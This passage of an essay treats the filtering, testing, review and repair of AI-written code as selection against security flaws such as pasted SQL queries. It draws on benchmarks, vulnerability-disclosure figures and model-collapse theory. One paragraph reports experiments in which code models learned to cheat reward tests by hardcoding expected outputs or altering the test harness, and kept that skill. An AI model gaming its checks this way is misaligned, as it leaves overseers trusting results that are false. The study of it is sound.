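The simplest way to choose code is by popularity, but Jahanshahi and Mockus note that selecting projects by stars or forks appears ineffective. They cite the SantaCoder developers, who found that training only on repositories with at least five stars made their model noticeably worse at programming. That result concerns ability, not security, but stars do not seem to guarantee clean code either. The repositories Liu and colleagues studied all had at least 100 stars, and agents had introduced at least one issue in 63% of them.

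A popularity filter would remove a lot of agent-written code, whatever its quality. Liu and colleagues began with 587,118 repositories that seemed to contain AI-labelled commits, and only 12,770 of them, about 2%, had 100 stars. Most human projects also have few stars, so the filter may not change the balance between human and agent-written code much.

The effect of removing near-duplicates depends on which version the laboratory keeps. A file with the pasted query and its repaired successor may differ in a single line, so the filter treats them as the same file and discards one. If the choice is random, the flawed version survives half the time. The OpenCoder developers, who described their dataset in 2024, preferred files with the most stars and the latest commit. Preferring recent files should favour repaired versions, although a popular old copy may still be kept instead.

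Seed-Coder's syntax check and readability scores do not use a file's later history, so a tidy file with the pasted query can stay in the training data even if its project fixed it years ago.

| Filter | What happens to a file with the pasted query |
|---|---|
| Number of stars | It stays if the project is popular |
| Removal of exact duplicates | One copy stays |
| Removal of near-duplicates, newest version kept | A repaired version replaces it, if the crawl contains one |
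| Syntax check and readability score | It stays if it is tidy |
| Security scanner | It goes if the scanner recognises the flaw |
| Version history | It goes if any project has fixed that exact file |

Only the last two filters select against the flaw itself, and they miss different flaws. A scanner can catch a pasted query in a program it has never scanned before, but only if somebody has written a rule for that weakness. Version history requires no rules and can reveal a subtle error in billing logic once a programmer has found it. Jahanshahi and Mockus propose going further and replacing old files with their repaired versions, so that the model trains on the correct code in the same setting. Their method would have to be run again for each new dataset because people keep finding bugs in old code.

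Searching version history for fixes also works only for exact copies of a file. If someone copied a vulnerable file and changed one character, the copy has a different fingerprint and the search finds no fix for it. The search also misses a flaw that a model has reproduced in different code.

A file may also lack a later fix because nobody looked at it. In the full dataset, 58% of files never changed after their first version. Jahanshahi and Mockus suspect that hardly anyone used them, since code that people rely on is seldom right the first time. A student's abandoned shop can contain the pasted query forever without anyone attacking or repairing it. Such files may become more common because agents make it easy to start a project. In a sample of 28 projects that Khosravani and Mockus checked, 19 had begun using OpenHands within a month of their creation. If the owners of such projects soon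 lose interest, the code will enter the next crawl with no history of repairs for a filter to use.

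## Compilers, tests and verifiers as selection

Much of the generated code in a dataset has already compiled and passed some tests before a laboratory filters the dataset. These checks work very unevenly, and the same test suite can have a selection strength, s, of 1 against one mistake and 0 against another in the same file.

He and colleagues illustrate their review with such a file, a short Python program that registers users on a website. It calls a function that has been removed from newer versions of the pandas library, so it stops with an error when run with those versions. It pastes the username, email address and password directly into an SQL command, which works for ordinary names but allows SQL injection. It also doesn't handle database errors, a defect that shows only when the database fails. A compile check accepts the program with all three defects. One test run exposes the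 missing function, but if a developer fixes only that, the program passes with the other two defects still in it.

The table gives rough values of s for common defects.

| Defect | Compile check | Ordinary tests | What detects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing bracket | 1 | 1 | Any compiler |
| Call to a function that a Python library has dropped | 0 | 1, if a test reaches that line | Running the program |
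| Wrong result for common inputs | 0 | Close to 1 | Almost any test |
| Wrong result for unusual inputs | 0 | Anywhere from 0 to 1 | A test that uses such an input |
| Pasted query | 0 | 0, unless a test input contains an apostrophe | A test that attacks the program, or a scanner with a rule for it |
| Missing overflow guard in C | 0 | 0 | A solver that searches for an input that causes the overflow |

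### A flaw that passes every ordinary test

Suppose a programmer writes three tests for the shop's order search:

```
assert search("ann", "lamp") == [17]
assert search("ann", "sofa") == []
assert search("bob", "lamp") == [23]
```

They check that the search finds an order, returns nothing when there is no match, and keeps customers apart. The pasted query and the parameterized query both pass. The tests run every line of the function, so a tool that measures test coverage would report 100%. Their selection strength against the pasted query is 0, and a hundred more product names would leave it there. One different test changes that:

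```
assert search("ann", "lamp' OR 'a'='a") == []
```

The pasted query returns everybody's orders and fails the test. The parameterized query looks for a product with that odd name, finds none and passes, so s is now 1. Writing the test takes a minute, but only a programmer who already has the attack in mind will write it. The attack is realistic. *Broken by Default* reports running one model's query code against a test database and extracting every record, including a made-up credit card number.

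### How many wrong programs pass

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) provides enough data to estimate s for ordinary wrong results. The study trained small code models on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with about three tests each, and also checked the answers against an extended set averaging 105 tests per exercise. For the main model, about 61% of answers passed the original tests and 50% passed both sets. If an answer that fails either set counts as wrong, the original tests accepted about one wrong answer in five, which gives an s of 0.79.

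However, some of the extra tests were faulty. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 answers that had passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, and judged 48% of them to be actually wrong. Counting only those as wrong, s is about 0.89. Three simple tests therefore select fairly strongly against wrong results in short programs.

The failure rate varied widely between exercises. A check before training had already found that the original tests accepted wrong answers on 77 of the 250 training exercises. On those exercises, 46% of the accepted answers failed the extra tests, compared with 2% on the rest. Tests for larger programs also accept wrong answers. Zhang cites an audit by Rajan (2026) of SWE-bench Verified and R2E-Gym, two collections of repair tasks from real projects, in which the tests for 25 to 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong patch.

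Even when tests reject most wrong programs, most of the programs they accept can be wrong if the task is hard enough. Suppose the tests accept every correct program and one wrong program in ten. If a model gets 80% of its attempts right, 98% of the accepted programs will be correct. If it gets 20% right, that falls to 71%, and at 1% it falls to 9%. Generating more attempts doesn't raise these percentages, because it adds correct and wrong programs in the same proportion. Laboratories that use tests to collect a model's solutions should therefore expect the highest share of wrong programs on problems at the edge of its ability.

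In *Software mutational robustness*, Schulte and colleagues (2014) randomly deleted, copied or swapped instructions in 22 programs and found that over 30% of the changes left all test results the same. Better test coverage made little difference. Many of the altered programs still did their job, so this is not a defect rate. But the tests don't filter out any harmful changes that pass, so these can persist like mutations below the drift barrier.

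### Working code and secure code

Several benchmarks run both ordinary tests and attacks on the same program. One of them, *BaxBench* (2025), has models write the server side of web applications in 392 tasks built from 28 scenarios. About half of the working programs were insecure.

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder benchmark, SusVibes, built from 186 features of real Python projects. Each feature once had a vulnerability that a programmer later repaired. The researchers deleted the feature and had coding agents write it again from a description that left out security. Tasks average 67 functional tests and between three and four security tests. The researchers kept a task only if the original vulnerable code passed the functional tests, so by design those tests exert no selection against the original flaw (s = 0).

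SWE-agent running Claude 4 Sonnet wrote working code more often than any other agent, in 57% of tasks, but its code was both working and secure in only 11.8%. About four in five of its working solutions were therefore vulnerable. In one task it wrote the password check for Django, a popular web framework. The function always gave the right answer, but it returned at once for accounts without a usable password, so an attacker can work out which usernames exist by timing the responses. A test that checks only the answer can't detect this flaw.

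Endor Labs, which sells code-security tools, runs a 200-task version of SusVibes. The table combines scores from its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* with a result the company published later for Claude Fable 5.1. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model and agent | Tested in 2026 | Works | Works and is secure | Insecure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, SWE-agent | February | 55.3% | 7.8% | 86% |
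| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | March | 78.2% | 10.6% | 86% |
| GPT-5.5, Cursor | April | 84.9% | 24.0% | 72% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Code | September | 87.2% | 37.4% | 57% |

Between Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.6, agents got much better at writing code that works, but the share of that working code that was insecure did not change, as we would expect if developers had selected models on functional tests alone. More recently, Fable 5.1 nearly doubled the security score of Fable 5, and *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored just below Fable 5.1. The scores don't show whether developers trained these models on security tests or whether more capable models know more about attacks. The choice of agent also affects how often the code works. With GPT-5.5, Cursor produced working code in 85% of tasks and Codex in 63%, although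 their security scores were almost equal.

Veracode, another security company, has tested models on simpler tasks for longer. Its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) found that more than 95% of generated programs had correct syntax, but only about 55% passed the security check, almost the same as two years earlier. By summer the best model, GPT-5.5, had reached 68%, while six of the eleven new models were still at 50 to 53%, according to Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026). Nearly perfect syntax and little average change in security fit the selection account well, because every compiler checks syntax but hardly any routine gate checks security. However, companies that sell scanners have an interest in reporting poor results. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that a study funded by the security firm Checkmarx found a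 similar rise in working code, from 44–61% of tasks for an earlier generation of models to 83–95% for the newest.

Results are much better when the attacks are familiar and the application is new. Amplifying, which studies the choices coding agents make, had GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 build applications, then attacked them with SQL injection, malicious file names and similar methods. Both agents met about 84% of the basic security requirements overall, but 92 to 96% with the FastAPI web framework and 73 to 75% with Next.js. SusVibes scores are lower partly because its tasks, like those of Wu and colleagues, come from places where programmers had already made mistakes.

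### When an imperfect gate is enough

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what happens when a gate reweights a model's outputs over many rounds. In their setup, people choose one of several generated images, and only the chosen images train the next model. The average score rises each round until only the highest-scoring images are left. Those images keep their initial proportions relative to one another.

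For code, the highest score might mean passing all the tests. The final model would then write the pasted query as often as that query appeared among the first model's passing programs. The proof assumes that the model copies its training data exactly. If the model also makes new mistakes, the load of a defect that no test detects keeps rising, as in the simple recursion.

A flaw that the tests can't detect can also spread because it comes with something that helps programs pass. Suppose a model writes 100 programs that query a database. Of these, 70 use parameterized queries, and 35 of them work. The other 30 paste the input into the query text, and 25 of them work, a higher share because pasting is simpler. After the tests remove the programs that fail, 25 of the remaining 60 contain a pasted query, so the share with the flaw has risen from 30% to 42%. Geneticists use the term hitchhiking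 for the similar case of a harmful mutation that spreads because it sits next to a useful one.

There is some evidence that secure code is harder to get working. When Zhao and colleagues had the agent list likely weaknesses before it started, its secure solutions rose from 11.8% to 14.5% of tasks, but its working solutions fell from 57% to 50%. When they named the exact weakness instead, secure solutions rose to only 15.1% and working ones fell to 55.4%. If this holds generally, functional tests slightly favour insecure code, so their selection coefficient (s) against some vulnerabilities is negative.

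Other theoretical work asks how good a verifier has to be. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, studied questions with two possible answers, where a model generates the answers and an imperfect verifier decides which to keep. With unlimited data, the next model becomes perfectly accurate if right answers outnumber wrong ones after filtering, and perfectly wrong otherwise. If p is the share of generated answers that are wrong, and the verifier is less likely to keep a wrong answer than a right one by a fraction s, the condition is:

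```
p × (1 - s) < 1 - p,   or   p < 1 / (2 - s)
```

Feng and colleagues' classifier can tolerate up to 50% wrong answers with no verifier, 67% when s is 0.5 and 91% when s is 0.9. The threshold in the simple recursion is much stricter, since s has to exceed the error rate just to keep some clean code. The thresholds differ because the classifier learns the majority answer, whereas a code model tends to reproduce the mixture. If 60% of generated queries are pasted, a gate with an s of 0.5 reduces that to 43%. The classifier would then always choose the safe query, but a model that copies frequencies would still paste 43% of the time.

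Feng and colleagues also show why selection by the model itself may not be enough. They trained a small model to calculate eigenvalues. Its single best prediction was correct 20% of the time. A set of 50 candidates included a correct one 60% of the time, but the candidate the model rated most probable was correct only 19% of the time. Selection by a stronger model isn't always better either. For news summaries written by Llama 2, selection by the newer Llama 3 gave worse results than selection by Llama 2.

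If the verifier has a consistent bias, the models end up sharing it. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, prove this for linear regression. Filtering improves the model at first by removing random error, but over many rounds the model converges on the parameter values built into the verifier. A stricter verifier changes how fast the model converges, but not the values it reaches. Early gains can be large. An image generator that started with 500 handwritten digits and retrained on filtered output for 40 rounds drew digits that looked about as good as those of a model trained on 60,000. For code, a biased verifier would be a test suite that expects prices rounded down when the shop's rules require rounding to the nearest cent. Each round would make the models more likely to round down.

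Repeated filtering with an unbiased verifier can remove nearly all of a model's original error. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) studies a verifier that has the right answers and accepts any response within a set tolerance of them. If the model's responses vary widely and the tolerance is tight, the accepted responses centre on the right answer instead of on the model's mistake. With a tolerance half as large as the random variation, about a sixteenth of the inherited squared error remains after one round, and the error shrinks geometrically over many rounds. But if the responses hardly vary, the verifier mostly accepts answers to questions the model already gets right, and the model improves little. A very tight tolerance can also leave too few examples, so when training updates only part of the model, stricter checking can make the model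 worse.

These results assume a fixed verifier that nobody manipulates. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), attackers who influenced the selection of images steered the models away from what users wanted, and adding a limited amount of real data did not prevent it. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) analyses preferences that shift along with the models, so the target can drift. Something similar could happen in coding if the same family of models writes both the programs and the tests.

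Even without compilers, tests or verifiers to filter the training data, a steady share of real data limits the damage, as human code does in the simple recursion. *A Theoretical Perspective* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that if a tenth of each training set is real, the accumulated shift away from the real data is at most ten times the shift in one generation.

Correcting flawed examples instead of discarding them also helps. In *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training*, Gillman, Freeman and colleagues (2024) retrained a model of human movement for 50 generations, using a physics simulator to correct each generated motion. The model did not collapse even when trained on as much synthetic data as real data. Their proof assumes an ideal corrector, which moves the output towards the best model of the true data. An automatic tool that replaces queries built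 by pasting text together with parameterized ones comes close to that ideal for one flaw, but no simulator can determine what a company's privacy rules should be.

### Rewarding the test instead of the task

Laboratories use tests both to choose training examples and to score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning, as the Qwen Team did for Qwen3-Coder-Next. Yi and colleagues report that DeepSeek-Coder's training also relies on accepting or rejecting generated examples. Feng and colleagues trace the method in programming to at least 2022, when Haluptzok and colleagues generated code and filtered out the incorrect samples. Calculating s for a laboratory's gate would require its tests and rejected programs, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish neither for their leading models.

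According to *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026), reinforcement learning on imperfect tests follows the same equations as natural selection. The outcome depends on J, the share of correct programs that the tests accept minus the share of wrong programs that they accept. Wrong programs die out if J is positive and take over if it is negative. If J is zero, training favors neither kind. J has the same sign as s. When tests accept 95% of correct programs and 20% of wrong ones, J is 0.75 and s is 0.79. Weak tests with a positive J slow learning but do not change where it ends. Rad and colleagues confirmed that the outcome changes at zero by training a model with 3 billion parameters on Python tasks with artificially corrupted test results.

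J is zero for the pasted query and the shop's three ordinary tests, but the load may still change because, in the same theory, the accepted programs also compete with one another. Training samples the most common version most often and so reinforces it most, until it replaces the rest. With only two accepted versions, the pasted query disappears if it starts in the minority and becomes universal if it starts in the majority, much as it would under low-temperature sampling. Filtering and retraining would have kept both shares constant.

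A weak test accepts the same wrong program every time, whereas Rad and colleagues treat test errors as random. Zhang measured the effect by training models on the same exercises, using either the original MBPP tests or the much larger set as the reward. Zhang fixed the main analyses in advance, did five runs of 400 steps for each set of tests, and repeated the comparison with two more model families.

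The original tests rewarded many incorrect answers. In about 12% of the groups of eight answers in which at least one passed, every passing answer failed the extra tests, so training pushed the model only towards incorrect answers. Yet the main model did almost as well on new exercises as the one trained with the larger set of tests, with a difference of 0.2 percentage points and an upper limit of 0.75. The share of undeserved reward stayed at about 15% throughout training, and untrained models already made the same mistakes. The weak tests failed to remove existing errors, but there is no sign that training with them added new ones.

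These models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and worked on short exercises, and larger models may behave differently. Zhang cites other experiments in which models learned to cheat, such as by writing the expected answers into the program or changing the code that runs the tests. This differs from a program passing by luck, because training now selects for skill at beating the test. A model may also keep that skill after its behaviour improves. In an experiment by Beigi and colleagues, cheating fell to 3% under a sound reward, but the ability to cheat remained.

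### Raising the selection strength

Better tests can close many of these gaps. Before training, Zhang had each base model answer every exercise 16 times and counted the answers that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. This check takes little compute and predicted well which exercises would later give undeserved reward (rank correlation 0.8), so a laboratory could repair the tests for those exercises first. Replacing three tests with about a hundred also removed most of the false reward, although it added little to the models' ability at this scale.

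Fuzzing, which runs a program on many random inputs, can expose the pasted query even if nobody has thought of the attack. If each input is ten random keyboard characters, about one in ten contains an apostrophe, which usually causes an error. Fifty inputs would almost certainly include at least one with an apostrophe. But a fuzzer that looks for errors won't detect a page that shows one customer's address to another, because the program runs without errors.

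A scanner with the right rule can raise s against SQL injection close to 1. In *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies*, Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues (2026) had five models complete risky programs in four languages and checked the results with CodeQL. Special prompts and fine-tuning both removed every case of SQL injection that the scanner could find. Missing input checks were much harder to fix, and some repairs introduced new weaknesses, often in the code the models had added to check input. SQL injection is easy to repair because the pasted query has a standard replacement, whereas a correct input check depends on what the program is for.

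Using several scanners helps only if they miss different flaws. Two scanners that each miss 20% of defective programs would together miss 4% if their failures were independent. The failures were not independent in *Broken by Default*, where six widely used tools together missed 88 of 90 flaws that a solver had proved, and CodeQL missed all 90. Most of these flaws were arithmetic overflows, and none of the tools does the arithmetic needed to detect them, so the six together exerted almost no selection against that kind of flaw.

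## Review before merging and repair afterwards

After the pasted query passes the tests, a reviewer can still reject it before the merge, or a programmer can repair it afterwards. Models now help with both review and repair.

### What human reviewers catch

A reviewer usually reads the diff, which lists the lines a pull request adds and removes. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) collected 350 merged pull requests, with their reviewers' comments, from 65 projects where people review carefully. In 66% of the pull requests, the problem was visible in the changed lines. In 21%, the reviewer also needed other code from the same file, and in 12% the evidence was in a file that depended on the changed one.

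A reviewer can see the flaw in the pasted query from the diff if the pull request contains the whole order search, but has to open another file if the new code only passes the customer's text to an older function that builds the query.

The comments don't show which problems reviewers missed. Kumar supposes, but has not tested, that a second reviewer would find 50 to 70% of the same problems. The rate for security flaws could be quite different, since only one of the 350 pull requests was a security fix. Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues cite a study suggesting that developers overestimate how well they can spot security problems in AI-written code.

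Reviewers also have far more to read. Agents' pull requests multiplied sixfold between March and September 2026, and the number of experienced reviewers can hardly have grown as fast. Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of pasted queries when reading a change properly, but has time to read only one change in three and approves the rest unread. The selection strength, s, falls from 0.6 to 0.2. With an error rate of 2% and no human code, the steady load in the models' output rises from 3.3% to 10%.

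Merge rates and review times would not reveal such a decline. If a project merges a smaller share of an agent's pull requests than of its own programmers', its reviewers may be catching more defects or rejecting features they never wanted. Reviewers may approve a change quickly because it is simple or because they did not read it.

### Models as reviewers

Kumar gave 100 of the pull requests to eight models and asked each for four to six problems per pull request. Another model, GPT-5.2, judged which of their comments matched comments from human reviewers. The best model found 31% of the problems that people had raised, and the worst found 21%. Between 19 and 42% of the models' comments were false or referred to code the models had not been shown. Adding information about the surrounding code and the tests lowered every model's overall score.

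These figures probably understate what a good AI reviewer can do. A correct comment about something the human reviewers missed did not count as a detection. The models received only about 2,000 tokens and could not open other files or run the program. Some pull requests added nearly 800 lines, too many to fit, so a model may never have seen the code that a person commented on. The eight models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, are also weaker than the best coding agents of late 2026.

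An earlier test, *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (2025), looked only at security. Amro and Alalfi submitted deliberately vulnerable programs to Copilot's review feature, then in public preview. Across seven datasets with hundreds of known vulnerabilities, Copilot made fewer than 20 comments, mostly about spelling and style. In a short example written to contain SQL injection, it flagged only spelling mistakes, so its selection strength against that defect was about zero. However, some of the pull requests in the test had up to a thousand files, which is not typical for a reviewer.

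Models have since become much better at finding vulnerabilities when asked. On CyberGym, an academic benchmark for this skill, they found under 20% at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). In the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest held by the American defence research agency DARPA, automatic systems found 54 of 63 planted vulnerabilities and patched most of them. They also found 18 previously unknown flaws in real open-source code. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) gives the average cost as about $152 per task.

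A routine review may still catch much less than these searches do, because it gets less computing time and a vaguer request. In a small example from Amro and Alalfi, Copilot's review feature skipped a configuration file that is important for a mobile app's security, but its chat feature found vulnerabilities in the file when they asked it to review it.

### When the author and the reviewer miss the same things

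A reviewer's average catch rate can be misleading if the reviewer tends to miss exactly the mistakes that the author tends to make. Ghanem adapts a formula that the software researchers Eckhardt and Lee devised for programs written by separate teams:

```
share of tasks in which a defect escapes
    = average of (chance that the author writes it × chance that the reviewer misses it)
    = average chance of writing it × average chance of missing it + covariance
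```

The covariance is positive if the author errs most on the same tasks where the reviewer misses most. The table shows an invented example in which half of all tasks involve a database.

| Task | Author writes a security flaw | Reviewer misses a flaw | Flaw escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a database | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| Without a database | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Average | 10% | 50% | 8% |

Flaws escape in 8% of tasks, more than the 5% predicted by multiplying the two averages. A laboratory that tested this reviewer on flaws planted evenly in both kinds of program would measure an s of 0.5, but s is 0.2 for the flaws the author actually writes. Ghanem proposes measuring the problem as the ratio of the two miss rates, here 80% to 50%, or 1.6. A ratio of 1 means the reviewer's misses are independent of the author's mistakes.

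People share blind spots too. Knight and Leveson found that 27 programs written independently by people to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. Ghanem cites two 2026 studies that repeated the experiment with coding agents and also found many shared failures. Goel and colleagues, whom Ghanem also cites, found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Panickssery and colleagues found that models judging text recognise and favour their own. These studies show that models often err together, but none of them measures the ratio for a model that reviews another model's pull requests. Ghanem only hypothesises that models fail together when they act as authors, defenders and testers.

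Models also increasingly find the same bugs. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports a rising rate of rediscovery, in which one party finds a vulnerability that another has already found. Better models would raise this rate even if their misses were independent, so the rise alone doesn't show that models share habits. If two models each find 20% of all bugs independently, the second will find 20% of the first one's discoveries, and that share rises to 85% if each model finds 85% of all bugs.

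A separate reviewer can probably be independent enough to catch well-known flaws. The effect of a one-sentence reminder in Wu and colleagues' tests suggests that a model can know about SQL injection and still paste user input into a query when nobody mentions security. Even the same model, given a different prompt, may therefore use knowledge in review that it didn't use when writing the code. A stronger model may also know about weaknesses that the first model never learned. Some misses are also random. Copilot made no comments when Amro and Alalfi first asked it to review one project, but seven when they asked again. Repeating a review helps with random misses but not with a blind spot that the writer and reviewer share.

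Having another company's model review the code is a limited safeguard, because most companies train on much of the same public code. Ghanem expects more from tools that work differently, such as scanners, fuzzers and proofs, though only for the flaws they cover. A human reviewer also loses some independence by reading the model's review before the code.

A second model can't make up for missing information either. If nobody has written down whether the shop's warehouse staff may see customers' addresses, a more capable reviewer probably won't help much.

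### Repair as selection late in life

A gene that makes its carriers ill in old age is harder for selection to remove than one that kills in childhood, because the carriers have usually had their children by then. The equivalent of having children for a program is being included in a crawl for training data. Repairing a flaw after the crawl protects the program's users, but the next model still learns the old version, so the repair has to come before the crawl to keep the flaw from reaching that model.

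How long flaws last therefore matters a great deal. If programmers repair a kind of flaw at a steady rate, 78% of the flaws will remain a year after the merge when repair takes four years on average, and 14% will remain when it takes six months.

Unlike a parent's genes, a training file can still be corrected after the crawl if the laboratory replaces its copy with a repaired version. Suppose ten of a dataset's 100 files contain the pasted query, and programmers repair all ten. If the laboratory replaces the old versions with the repaired ones, the load falls from 10% to zero. If it adds the repaired versions but keeps the old ones, ten of 110 files are still defective, and the load is 9.1%. The many outdated files in The Stack v2 show that laboratories don't always replace old versions.

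### Automatic repair

*Securing AI-Generated Code* (Surikov, 2026) tested whether models can repair code immediately after writing it. Four Claude models each wrote Python programs for 26 risky tasks covering nine types of weakness. A separate Claude model reviewed each program, and the model that wrote it then revised it using the reviewer's findings and some general security advice. Two scanners, CodeQL and Bandit, counted the security issues before and after the revision.

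The scanners found an average of 1.34 issues per program before the repairs and 42% fewer afterwards. When the author model also received the scanners' own warnings, the reduction was 57%. A reviewer from the same family of models was therefore still useful. The additional gain from the warnings is harder to interpret, because the same scanners supplied the warnings and counted the results. Surikov also checked only that the repaired programs had valid syntax, so a repair that broke a feature could still have counted as a success.

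Depending on the model and the setup, 15 to 22% of the repairs introduced a type of issue that the scanners had not found in the original program. The repairs that Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues tested had the same side effect. In the simple recursion, such a repair raises the repair rate, b, for one defect and the error rate, u, for another. A laboratory that tracks only the pasted query would see the load of that defect fall and could miss the rise in other defects.

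Models seem to repair flaws more easily when something else has located them. Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues cite one experiment in which Copilot's chat feature, given a scanner's warnings, fixed up to 55.5% of the weaknesses. In another, models that had to find the weaknesses themselves achieved improvements of up to 28%. The two experiments used different programs, so the comparison is only suggestive.

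### Thousands of discoveries and few confirmed patches

In 2026, AI companies began to search widely used software for vulnerabilities on a large scale. Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), it gives companies and open-source groups access to Anthropic's Mythos model so that they can search critical software. Anthropic also reports some of the flaws to open-source projects itself and publishes a running count. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) gives the figures for 2 November:

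| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities that models had found | 37,966 |
| Of these, checked by outside reviewers | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Disclosed to the projects | 5,087 |
| Marked as fixed in the public ledger | 217 |

In another recent search, Claude found 493 security issues in 25 important open-source projects, or about 20 per project, as Ticong reports in *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code* (2026). Some were protections that had been switched off unnoticed, and others led to fixes in OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to remote computers.

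The security company VulnCheck considers the number of fixes a failure. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) points out that Anthropic's total grew by nearly 12,000 between 8 September and 2 November, while the ledger gained only 15 fixes. But most of the 37,966 candidates have not yet reached a maintainer, so the 5,087 disclosed flaws are a better baseline, and maintainers had fixed 4% of those. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives a later figure of 629 confirmed patches, or 12%. The ledger may lag behind, since VulnCheck had counted 442 CVEs that credit Anthropic. KIberblick adds that the ledger omits flaws that Glasswing's partners find and patch in their own products.

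Checking is a bottleneck even before maintainers get involved. Anthropic's models added about 215 candidates a day from early September to early November, while outside reviewers checked only about 20 a day from late August to early November. Anthropic also describes human validation as the limiting step.

The reviewers confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they checked, a rate that VulnCheck questions. Confirmed flaws rose by 1,433 between 26 August and 2 November, but checked candidates rose by only 1,368, so some earlier verdicts must have changed. VulnCheck also notes that Anthropic has marked more than 1,650 findings as duplicates. These duplicates do not by themselves contradict the 94.2% rate, because a duplicate can still be a real flaw.

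Without human checks, the rate can be much lower. Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a free service for open-source projects, sends the model's findings straight to maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a common tool for transferring data, received 34 reports that have been published. They rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, accepted six as minor vulnerabilities and had not yet assessed the other nine. Curl is only one project, but these reports show how automatic discovery can add to reviewers' work.

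For flaws reported from January 2027 onwards, Anthropic will give maintainers 30 days before it publishes a serious vulnerability and 45 days before it publishes any other, instead of 90. The company argues that models can help write the patch and that someone else is likely to find the same flaw soon. It makes exceptions for software that is hard to update. Publication could also help training, because a laboratory can remove a file with a known vulnerability from its training data even if the maintainer has not repaired it.

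### Proof instead of judgement

Formal verification can replace a reviewer's judgement for some defects. Someone states a property in mathematical form, such as "this program never writes outside its own memory", and writes a proof that the program always has it. A small program called a proof checker then tests every step. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), formal verification has historically taken years of expert work, which ruled it out for most software. Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic had Claude write proofs for 123 open-source libraries.

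The libraries already had fuzz tests, and the team converted these into mathematical statements. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved that each of 239 compiled test programs ends normally for any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. A fuzzer can try only some of these inputs. The guarantee covers only the test programs, not every way of using a library, and it holds on a mathematical model of one type of processor and of Linux.

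OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines. While writing them, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and it prepared fixes. One of the bugs was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

With a proof checker, nobody needs to read 180 million lines to trust the result. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) explains that the checker rejects any invalid proof, so a model that invents a step must try again. The checker is therefore an external gate even when the same model wrote both the program and the proof. Within the proof's scope, its selection strength against memory errors is 1, including those caused by a missing overflow guard, a defect that ordinary scanners almost always miss.

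The same proofs have a selection strength of 0 against the pasted query, because an order search that returns everybody's orders still ends normally. To rule that out, somebody has to specify and prove that a search returns only the customer's own orders. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that writing the right specification is now the bottleneck. They describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to express a code library in mathematical form and got 16 pull requests with fixes. They accept that the bugs were real but say such a run does not establish that the code is correct, because a proof covers only its own model of the program and its own specification. If a language model also writes the specification, the code author's blind spots can recur in it.

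### Does repair keep up, and where?

Anthropic's programme probably repairs far fewer flaws than agents add. Its 629 confirmed patches amount to about 80 a month since April. Agents drafted 110 million pull requests in September, and if only one in a million added a vulnerability, that would be 110 new ones in a month. Many of those pull requests belong to private projects or will never be merged, and other companies also find and fix flaws. But the true rate is probably much higher than one in a million, since scanners flagged about 7.5 security issues per 100 commits in Liu and colleagues' study of agents' code.

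The balance may be better in the most important software. Models have found thousands of old flaws in a few hundred well-known projects, where each repair protects many users. Researchers could test this by scanning the same projects again after a year and checking when each newly found flaw entered the code. If most were there before the first scan, there would still be a backlog of old flaws to find. Otherwise, agents and programmers would have added most of them since that scan.

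These projects make up a much smaller share of a training set than of the software people use. Anthropic's 5,087 disclosed flaws came from 680 projects, whereas Khosravani and Mockus searched more than 180 million repositories. If 1% of the 87 million files in the cleaned version of The Stack v2 contain a vulnerability, there are 870,000 vulnerable files. Even if each of the 5,087 reports led to the repair of a different one, the repair rate, b, would be only about 0.6%. OSS Scanner is also unlikely to reach abandoned code, because maintainers have to apply for it and abandoned projects have none.

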